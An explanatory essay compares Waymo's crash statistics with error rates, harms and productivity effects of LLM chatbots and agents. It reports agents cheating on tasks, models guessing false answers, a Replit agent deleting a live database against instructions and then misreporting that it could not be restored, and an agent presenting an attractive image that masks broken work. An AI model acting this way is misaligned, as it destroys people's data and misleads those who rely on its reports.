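Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, according to Hubbard. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the state has published comparable data. Police reports for 2022 give about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles nationwide. Waymo's cars therefore appear to crash nearly twice as often as cars driven by people.

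But the two figures count different things. California counts any contact, however slight, while the other figure relies on police records, and most people don't call the police about a scraped bumper. Waymo cites a federal estimate that 32% of crashes with injuries, and well over half of those with only property damage, never reach police records. Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those Waymo reported to the federal government changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour.

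One way around this is to read the crash reports. For *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed 736 crashes of automated cars from several companies. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, and answered "yes" or "maybe" for 17% of those involving Waymo's driverless cars. If that share still holds, only about one of California's six collisions per million miles belongs in a comparison with police records.

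A robotaxi company's crash record covers only its own cars, so the matching human figure is crashed vehicles per mile. A collision between two cars counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. Comparing robotaxis with the US rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles would therefore make them look more than 70% worse than they are.

Roads also differ, so Waymo's researchers take human crashes and mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. They can't match the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. None of the cities gets much snow, so the comparison can't be used to judge how well the cars drive in it.

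Because some crashes go unreported, researchers focus on severe ones, in which someone is hurt or an airbag goes off. Waymo also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without that correction, its latest overall reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%.

### Waymo's record

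Waymo's own researchers wrote the main peer-reviewed studies. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), it found 80% fewer crashes with injuries than the human benchmark and 55% fewer crashes that police would record. A 2025 follow-up covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

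By the end of June 2026, Waymo's total was 271.3 million miles. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences Waymo published.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
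| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 88 | 169 | −48% |
| Injury, pedestrian involved | 7 | 93 | −93% |
| Injury, cyclist involved | 9 | 65 | −86% |

Waymo's cars have almost eliminated injuries at intersections but only halved those from rear-end crashes, in which a robotaxi can do little about the driver behind it. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. The cars were rear-ended 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance.

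Teoh and colleagues provide the best independent check, though their paper had not yet been peer reviewed in July 2026. They found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries, over about 50 million driverless miles to the end of 2024. They judged that the Waymo was clearly the main contributor to 5 of the 64 reportable crashes and possibly to 5 more. Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on very few miles.

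The injury results agree closely, at 81% and 82%, despite large differences in method. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo adds crashes that police never recorded and weights the figure towards the busy streets where its cars work. IIHS uses the whole urban area and doesn't add unrecorded crashes. Comparing Waymo's own rate of 0.67 in the city with the IIHS benchmark would shrink the reduction from 90% to 47%. That comparison would be unfair to Waymo, because its 0.67 includes every alleged injury, even ones that nobody would normally report, and IIHS left many of those out. The overall result is hard to dismiss because two quite different methods support it, but the exact percentage for any one city is much less reliable.

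Some of the benefit comes from empty cars, since nearly half of the Waymos in the reportable crashes that IIHS studied had nobody aboard to be hurt. This can't explain most of the gap, because airbags go off whether or not the car is empty, and crashes that set off airbags are also down by 82%. But empty driving adds traffic. If 52% of miles carry a rider, as in California's latest quarter, Waymo has about 1.3 injury crashes for every million miles it carries riders, which is still only about a third of the human benchmark.

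Comparing Waymo with average drivers also means comparing it with drunk and distracted ones. IIHS accepts this as a fair way to judge whether robotaxis improve on present traffic, but it doesn't show whether they drive as well as a careful person could. The human figures also combine old cars with new ones, which are safer. The insurer Swiss Re and Waymo examined this using insurance claims covering 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

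Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which the Waymo made no contact with another vehicle, because police data don't count vehicles that weren't in contact. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway driver who tried to get around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The comparison excludes that crash because it happened on a freeway, but a similar crash on a city street would also be excluded unless one of the vehicles hit the Waymo. Human drivers cause such crashes too, and nobody knows whether robotaxis cause more of them.

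The count of three serious crashes may also rise, because Waymo classifies them from police reports and some reports arrive late. Even with ten more serious crashes, the reduction would be about 78%.

### What the miles can show about deaths

Deaths are so rare that the same mileage shows far less about them. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/q rule given earlier, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so 3.9 million miles without one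 would be enough, and the same fleet could drive that in two months.

Driving the 275 million miles would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers, and only if nobody died. Kalra and Paddock estimated that if the cars kill 20% fewer people than human drivers do, a tester would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same fleet would take 500 years to drive that far. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars were safe through driving alone before releasing them.

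Their assumptions of a 100-car fleet and a 20% safety improvement made the task look longer than it has turned out to be. Waymo has 4,000 cars, and its reductions in other severe crashes are far larger than 20%. Larger differences take much less evidence to demonstrate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) also points out that estimates in the billions of miles relied on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when there are only a few fatal crashes, and it proposes a method for counts from zero to ten.

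Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of Kalra and Paddock's lower limit, but they included deaths. Reyes Law's *Has Waymo Caused a Fatal Crash*, a law firm's review of the records, lists three fatal crashes involving Waymos up to August 2026 and finds no proof that a Waymo caused any of them. A fair comparison also counts fatal crashes in which the human driver was not at fault. In the cities IIHS studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's distance.

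Waymos have been involved in three fatal crashes, half the six expected if they were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, but chance could easily produce that difference. Even if they were equally dangerous, there would be about a 15% probability of three or fewer fatal crashes. Waymo itself says it hasn't driven enough to reach a statistically significant result on deaths.

That could change soon. If the count of fatal crashes stayed at three, a simple test at 95% confidence would favour Waymo after about 350 million miles, which its fleet probably reached in the autumn of 2026. One more fatal crash would raise that distance to about 415 million miles. In either case, the size of the improvement would remain very uncertain. The result would also cover a mix of past software versions, which Waymo pools to get enough miles, and would come mostly from city streets, where people drive more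 slowly than on the freeways Waymo is now adding.

The available evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that Waymo causes fewer injuries. It is reasonable to infer that it also causes fewer deaths, because serious injuries have fallen so much, but the data on deaths don't yet prove this.

### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco in 2023. On October 2 that year, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

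A human driver had caused the original crash and fled. But on October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. The department said Cruise had at first shown it a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November. A year later, the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false crash report and agreed to pay $500,000.

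In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited the time and money needed to expand, along with growing competition. Those reasons are plausible given how much Waymo still loses, so the closure shouldn't be attributed to the crash alone. But Cruise lost its permits, its revenue and much of its staff because of the crash, which left it further from making a profit.

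Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco and found about 59 crashes per million miles in Cruise's driverless pilot and 64 in its commercial service, compared with about 14 for Waymo. The benchmark for human ride-hail drivers was above Waymo's rate but well below both of Cruise's. Cruise's figures include minor contacts and cover only about 750,000 miles, but at these rates that distance still produces dozens of crashes.

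On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. Waymo reported the accident the same day, and the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation covering about 3,067 vehicles. Waymo kept its permits and continued to expand. The accident is not directly comparable to the Cruise case because the injuries were much less serious, but Waymo also had a far better record, and no regulator accused it of hiding part of the event.

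An average crash rate therefore doesn't show what regulators and the public will accept. IIHS researchers describe the Cruise crash and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian as enough to shut down both programmes. A formula with a fixed loss per error doesn't account for this, because one badly handled accident can cost a robotaxi company billions of dollars.

### How often LLM products get things wrong

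No one has an error rate for chatbots equivalent to crashes per million miles. Providers don't have to count their products' errors, and often can't, because many users never notice the errors. Researchers instead test models on chosen questions.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly changed versions of a question, their average fell to 86%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

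The researchers based the questions on ones that some model had already got wrong, so the test probably overstates how often people meet errors in daily use. But it still shows that a user who gets a good answer once has little assurance that a colleague who words the question differently will get one too. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary tests measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. Vance made the same complaint when comparing test scores with driving.

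A model does less harm when it declines to answer than when it guesses wrong. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October results were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

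These percentages measure how often a model gives a false answer, rather than declining to answer, when it can't answer correctly. Suppose a model can't correctly answer 40 of 100 questions. At Astra's rate it would give about 24 false answers and decline 16 times. At Argon's rate it would give fewer than two. A model that answers more questions correctly can therefore give users more false answers than a weaker model that declines more often. Astra was second in the firm's overall ranking when its rate was 59%, so a tendency to guess evidently doesn't prevent commercial success.

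Agents can also cheat to finish a task. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), the security company Gray Swan measured how often they did so in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Astra did best on this test but worst on guessing among the four models compared earlier, so no single error rate describes it.

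The hypothetical agent from earlier does tasks that are worth $50 and cost $5. If it cheats on 0.8% of them, a buyer comes out ahead without checking its work as long as the average cheat does less than about $5,600 of damage. At 4.1%, the limit is about $1,000. Cheating on office paperwork would probably do less damage than that, but an agent with access to a bank's systems could do far more. Test scenarios may provoke more or less cheating than real work does, so these rates are better for comparing models than for predicting losses.

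Chatbots can also get ordinary factual questions wrong. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on how to vote. In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

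### Why people use them anyway

Chatbots have more than a billion users, even though they have error rates of roughly one in seven on some subjects. A taxi service that took passengers to the wrong address that often would soon have no customers. Chatbot users tolerate mistakes partly because many of the errors do little harm, are visible and are easy to undo.

Users don't need a chatbot to be right 99% of the time when its mistakes are minor or easy to fix. Suppose it suggests a soup recipe with too much salt, a spreadsheet formula that returns an error, and a letter in the wrong tone. The cook loses some soup. The spreadsheet's owner sees the error at once and spends a minute asking again. The letter's author changes a sentence before sending it.

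Coding fits this pattern surprisingly well for technical work. It is obvious when a program doesn't run, and programmers keep old versions they can go back to.

But wide use doesn't prove that users have weighed the errors and accepted them. People may tolerate hard-to-spot errors mainly because they don't notice them. In the case of the election answers, someone who asks for a registration deadline doesn't know the date, so they can't tell when the answer is wrong. If they find out after the deadline, a correction won't restore their vote. The provider loses nothing from the mistake and may never learn of it.

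### When a chatbot's mistake is expensive

The best-known legal case about a chatbot's mistake involved a modest sum. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told Moffatt to buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

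In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled that Air Canada had been negligent. The airline had argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the company responsible for all the information on its website. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The chatbot conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the tribunal did not find that the chatbot used an LLM, though people often cite the ruling as a warning about LLMs. The decision also came from a small-claims body and binds no other court. But under the ruling, the company that chose to use a chatbot bears the loss, and this reasoning applies equally to newer chatbots.

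Even so, the sum is small enough to support the explanation above. If a chatbot saves an airline C$5 each time it replaces a phone call, and a mistake costs C$650 in compensation, the airline breaks even at one mistake in about 130 conversations. Companies would still use chatbots even if courts enforced every claim of this size.

When a user dies, a chatbot's maker can face a lawsuit. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of intense conversations with one of the chatbots. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with her and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms.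 The settlement did not establish whether the chatbot's words caused her son's death, and at that point no jury had decided that question in any chatbot case.

OpenAI is facing similar claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued it that August, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its answer in November, OpenAI denied causing his death and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. Seven more lawsuits followed that month, four of them over suicides. These are allegations, and the cause of a suicide is very hard to establish, particularly when the person was already ill or in distress before turning to a chatbot.

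Even rare events affect many people at ChatGPT's scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With ChatGPT's current 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be 1.8 million people. If ChatGPT responded badly to only one in 1,000 of them, 1,800 people a week would get a bad reply at a dangerous moment. Good replies might help many of the others, but no published data allow anyone to weigh that benefit against the harm.

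These cases show that errors in text can cause serious harm. The errors are also hard to notice, because the person at risk may welcome the replies that do the damage. A teenager in a crisis should not have to check a chatbot's answers.

### Agents with access to live systems

An agent can cause losses without persuading anyone. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from the coding-tool company Replit. By his account, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives while under his instructions to change nothing. It also told him that the data could not be restored, but he was able to recover it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

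In February 2026, the Financial Times reported a larger accident at Amazon. The company's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and rebuilt a system it was working on, which interrupted one of Amazon's cloud services for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon replied that the interruption was limited to one service in part of China, and blamed a person who had given the agent broader permissions than intended.

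Amazon's reply is partly fair, since a human engineer with the same access could have made the same mistake. It also points to the main remedy, which is to limit the loss from an error. Backups, narrow permissions and human approval for destructive actions do this without making the model more accurate. Lemkin got his data back because someone had built a way to undo the deletion.

Nobody can undo a car crash this way, so agents have an economic advantage here, but that advantage depends on each customer setting up the protections.

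The total size of these losses is unknown. Two well-publicised accidents can't give a rate, because nobody has published how many tasks agents complete with similar access. Companies also have good reason not to disclose their own failures. Crash data for robotaxis are much better than anything available for agents, so the better-documented injuries from cars are not evidence that only cars do serious harm.

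### Users and bystanders

People judge robotaxis more strictly than chatbots partly because a robotaxi can injure people who didn't choose the ride, such as pedestrians and other drivers. When the car is empty, they are the only people it could injure. A chatbot's mistakes usually affect the person who typed the question.

Some road safety officials think people judge self-driving cars too strictly. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who leads GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, complains that people expect autonomous vehicles "to be flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that are slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. By the figures above, pedestrians have gained a great deal from Waymo, with 7 injury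 crashes instead of the expected 93.

Others object to the way the risk is imposed. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes the argument that a drug company can't escape the rules for trials by pointing out that some cancer patients would have died anyway. He finds both sides compelling. The comparison has a weakness, since human drivers also endanger pedestrians without their consent, and no one can walk through a city and avoid all drivers. But it is fair to expect more of a company testing a new product on public streets than of an ordinary driver, including honest crash reports and a way to stop the test. Cruise failed to report honestly on a crash, and California then stopped its driverless testing.

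The contrast with LLM products holds when someone privately asks about a recipe, but it quickly weakens when the answer affects other people. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her son's delusions about her before he killed her and himself. The claim is unproven, but it concerns harm to someone other than the user. In less extreme cases, a tenant may receive a letter that misstates the law, or a patient's doctor may trust a faulty summary. The executives in Lemkin's database also had no say in whether an agent could delete their records.

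Agents increase the number of such people because they act on others' accounts, money and data. The person who assigns the task saves time, but much of the loss from a mistake may fall on someone else. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi can identify the company from the name on the car, while someone harmed by an agent's mistake may not know that an agent was involved.

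## What experiments and surveys show about how soon AI pays off for users

Even a product that makes few mistakes can take a long time to produce benefits, and that time differs for the developer, the user and the employer.

The developer's delay is the time from the start of a project to its first revenue. Google began the self-driving project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo took its first paying riders about nine years later, at the end of 2018, with safety drivers still in most of the cars. OpenAI started in late 2015 and began charging for access to a language model in 2020, a little under five years later. It sold subscriptions to ChatGPT about two months after releasing it in November 2022, but those two months understate the delay because the research was already done.

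Users of both products then benefit within minutes, and robotaxi riders evidently value the trip, since they pay nearly $20 for it on average.

LLM products can be slow to pay off for employers. A hypothetical firm with 1,000 staff, who each cost it $100,000 a year, buys everyone a $20 monthly subscription and spends $500 a head on training. If the chatbot saves 3% of working time, that time is worth $3 million a year, while the subscriptions cost $240,000 a year and the training costs $500,000 once. If half of the saved time goes into work that the firm can sell, the firm recovers the training cost in about five months. If only a tenth does, recovery takes more than eight years, even though the staff save the same amount of time.

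### Trials with support staff and programmers

*Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2023, journal version 2025), studied one of the first large deployments. A software company gave its customer-support staff an assistant, running on an early GPT model from OpenAI, that suggested replies during live chats. The company introduced it in stages, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare staff who had it with colleagues who didn't have it yet.

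The 2023 version covered 5,179 workers. With access to the assistant, they resolved about 14% more issues per hour, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Newer and less-skilled workers gained about a third, while the most skilled gained little, a pattern that *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) also highlights. This is probably because the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers, who had nothing to learn from it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, suggests that AI can disrupt the way top performers work. It also notes that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little average change in customer satisfaction, so the benefit was mainly speed.

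The employer benefited quickly in this case because it already counted resolved issues, and a worker who finished a chat early could take the next customer.

Programmers' output is harder to measure. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combined randomised trials of GitHub Copilot with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and a large unnamed company. In 2022 and 2023, Copilot mostly suggested the next few lines of code. Developers who used it completed about 26% more pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for review. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers again gained more. The result is encouraging, but developers can also raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests.

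The evaluation group METR instead measured how long tasks took. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), it recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

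Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so they spent much of their time reading code they threw away.

METR's result is consistent with the two larger trials, because its developers knew their own code extremely well and experienced people gained least in both of those trials. The more troubling finding is that the developers were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Chatbot users can believe they are benefiting when they aren't, whereas a rider can tell whether a car has reached the airport.

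METR started a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had moved on to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who had been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so the results for both groups are consistent with AI having no effect.

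METR thinks AI probably saved more time than the trial measured, because the trial missed many of the cases in which AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also discouraged some developers from taking part.

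Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time for eight of them by 5% and for the other two by 90%. With all ten in the trial, the measured saving is 22%. If the developer keeps the last two out of the trial, the measured saving drops to 5%.

It is therefore reasonable to believe that by early 2026 AI was saving experienced developers time, but the trial can't establish how much.

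### What Danish pay records show

If AI makes people more productive, we might expect their pay to rise. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) tested this in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed most useful, including software developers, teachers, accountants and office clerks. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to monthly records of pay and hours.

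The researchers compared how pay changed for chatbot users and for similar non-users after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By December 2024 the difference was close to zero, and their estimates rule out an average effect above 2%. They found the same for hours. They found no effect even among people who used chatbots every day or who reported large gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots didn't hire more or fewer people than others.

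The 2026 estimates are strong evidence that chatbots had not transformed Danish pay within two years, but weaker evidence that they had been useless. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), estimated the average time saving at 3%, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. If workers received a third of that as higher pay, their earnings would rise by 1%, too little for the 2026 estimates to detect.

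Pay is also an indirect measure of output. If an employer kept the whole benefit of AI, the pay data would look the same as if there had been no benefit. The study could not test whether employers were producing or selling more, because its data on company finances ended in 2022.

The comparison can also leave out effects on people who don't use chatbots. About 4% of non-users had new work because of chatbots. Among teachers who didn't use them, the figure was 10%, and much of that work involved dealing with pupils who did.

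However, chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, and the pay of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other employed people. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots give newcomers expertise they would otherwise lack. That fits the larger gains for beginners in the trials, but ambitious people may be more likely both to try new tools and to change jobs.

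Evidence from companies is thinner. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2026 study by Yotzov and colleagues of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Generative AI was already widespread among these firms, but they perceived little effect on employment or productivity. These outcomes are closer to what an employer cares about than Danish workers' earnings are, but the findings rest on the firms' own judgement.

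### Where the saved time goes

The Danish chatbot users could give more than one answer about how they used the time they saved. 85% said they put it into other job tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. A teacher who plans a lesson in half the time and uses the saved time to improve it may teach better, but the teacher's hours and the school's budget won't change.

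Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. In workplaces that encouraged or invested in chatbots, about 18% of users had taken on entirely new tasks. Across the 11 occupations, 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI's output or keeping its use within the rules, and 26% involved fitting AI into the way people already worked.

The first group is the checking work described earlier, and it may be permanent. The second looks more like an investment. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity dips or stands still before it rises. This happens because a firm first spends time on training and reorganisation, which its accounts record as a cost. Humlum and Vestergaard think some Danish employers may be at the bottom of this curve. That is plausible, but two years of data aren't enough to distinguish a firm that is still adjusting from one that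 has little to gain.

In software teams, someone other than the AI's user often has to check the work. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes records that the analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output.

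This doesn't necessarily mean the teams were worse off, because writing code takes much longer than reviewing it. If a change takes 10 hours to write and 1 to review, and AI cuts the writing to 8 hours while the review time doubles, the total still falls from 11 hours to 10. If the review time triples, the saving disappears. The programmer would report a 20% gain in both cases. Incidents are the greater concern, since a single one can outweigh many hours saved on writing code.

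Speed can also exaggerate value because agents make it easy to do things that nobody would have done by hand. Suppose a developer uses an agent to build a chart of error reports in 2 hours, when it would have taken 20 hours without the agent. The task went ten times faster, but if the chart is worth only 3 hours of the developer's time, the gain is 1 hour, not 18. In a May survey, METR (2026) asked separately about increases in speed and in value, but warned that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

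Pay also adjusts slowly. Most of the Danish workers negotiate their pay once a year, so someone who became faster at work in the spring of 2024 may have had only one chance to ask for a raise before the data ended.

### Scientists save time and fall behind on testing

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how AI had affected their work. Nearly half used some form of it every day. The scientists reported saving almost seven hours a week, several times the Danish average, and mostly spent those hours on more research.

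The seven-hour average covers only scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). Nearly half of them spent more than a quarter of the time they saved on checking AI's output. If the seven-hour figure doesn't already subtract checking time, a scientist in that half with average savings has at most about five and a quarter hours left.

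The survey came from MIT FutureTech, Google and Google DeepMind, and the last two have an interest in the result. The developers in METR's study badly misjudged their own speed, so the seven-hour figure may also be far off. The scientists' answers about their backlogs are more informative because they don't make the product look good. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

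AI has made it quicker to read papers, analyse data and propose ideas, but it has done less for physical experiments. A laboratory that can test only ten ideas a month won't make more discoveries by having twenty unless AI also helps its scientists choose better ideas to test. Codreanu told Gamble that the work AI may still do poorly continues to hold back discovery.

The same could happen in an office where contracts take an hour to draft but three weeks to get through the legal department. The user benefits on the first day, but the employer has to wait until someone speeds up the slowest step, which may mean hiring people or buying equipment.

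*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. The total amount of checking must be higher, because the chat records don't include checks made outside the chat, such as looking through a microscope.

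### Handing over a whole project

All of these studies concern people who work with AI. If a company can hand an entire project to AI instead, the employer could see a financial benefit much sooner, because savings from not paying a freelancer are much easier to find in the accounts than 20 minutes of saved work.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including 3D models, floor plans, videos and data analysis. The projects had taken professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, with averages of 28.9 hours and about $633. An agent receives the client's instructions and files. Human judges compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

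In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for the new model, against 17.9% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better software around the models contributed to the rise. In its mid-2026 tests, for example, the Center had a second agent criticise each piece of work until it approved the work or the budget ran out.

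A client can't simply hand over 41.3% of projects, because nobody knows in advance which ones will succeed. Suppose that the client lets an agent try first, spends half an hour checking the result, at a cost of $30, and hires a freelancer if it isn't good enough. Trying the agent pays when

p × H > a + k

where p is the chance of success, H the freelancer's price, a the cost of the agent's attempt and k the checking cost. The Center limited spending to $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The table gives the success rate a client would need if an attempt used up the whole budget.

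| Freelancer's price | Attempt costs $50 | Attempt costs $150 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 (median project) | 40% | 90% |
| $633 (average project) | 13% | 28% |

At a 41.3% success rate, the agent pays for itself on the larger project with either budget, but on the smaller one only if the attempt is cheap. Many attempts probably cost less than the limit, which would improve the return. The calculation assumes that the agent is as likely to succeed on expensive projects as on cheaper ones. The Center's finding that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer gives this some support, though METR and Ord found a different pattern in software tasks.

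The weakest assumption is that half an hour is enough to catch every bad result. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was meant to show was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have been satisfied. Automating the check doesn't solve this yet. The Center's AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%.

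The index also covers only part of the market. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves talking to the client, work whose results take time to appear, and programming that a judge can't easily view on a screen. Leaving out client contact probably makes agents look better than they would in an ordinary job, but leaving out some programming may make them look worse, because coding is one of their strengths.

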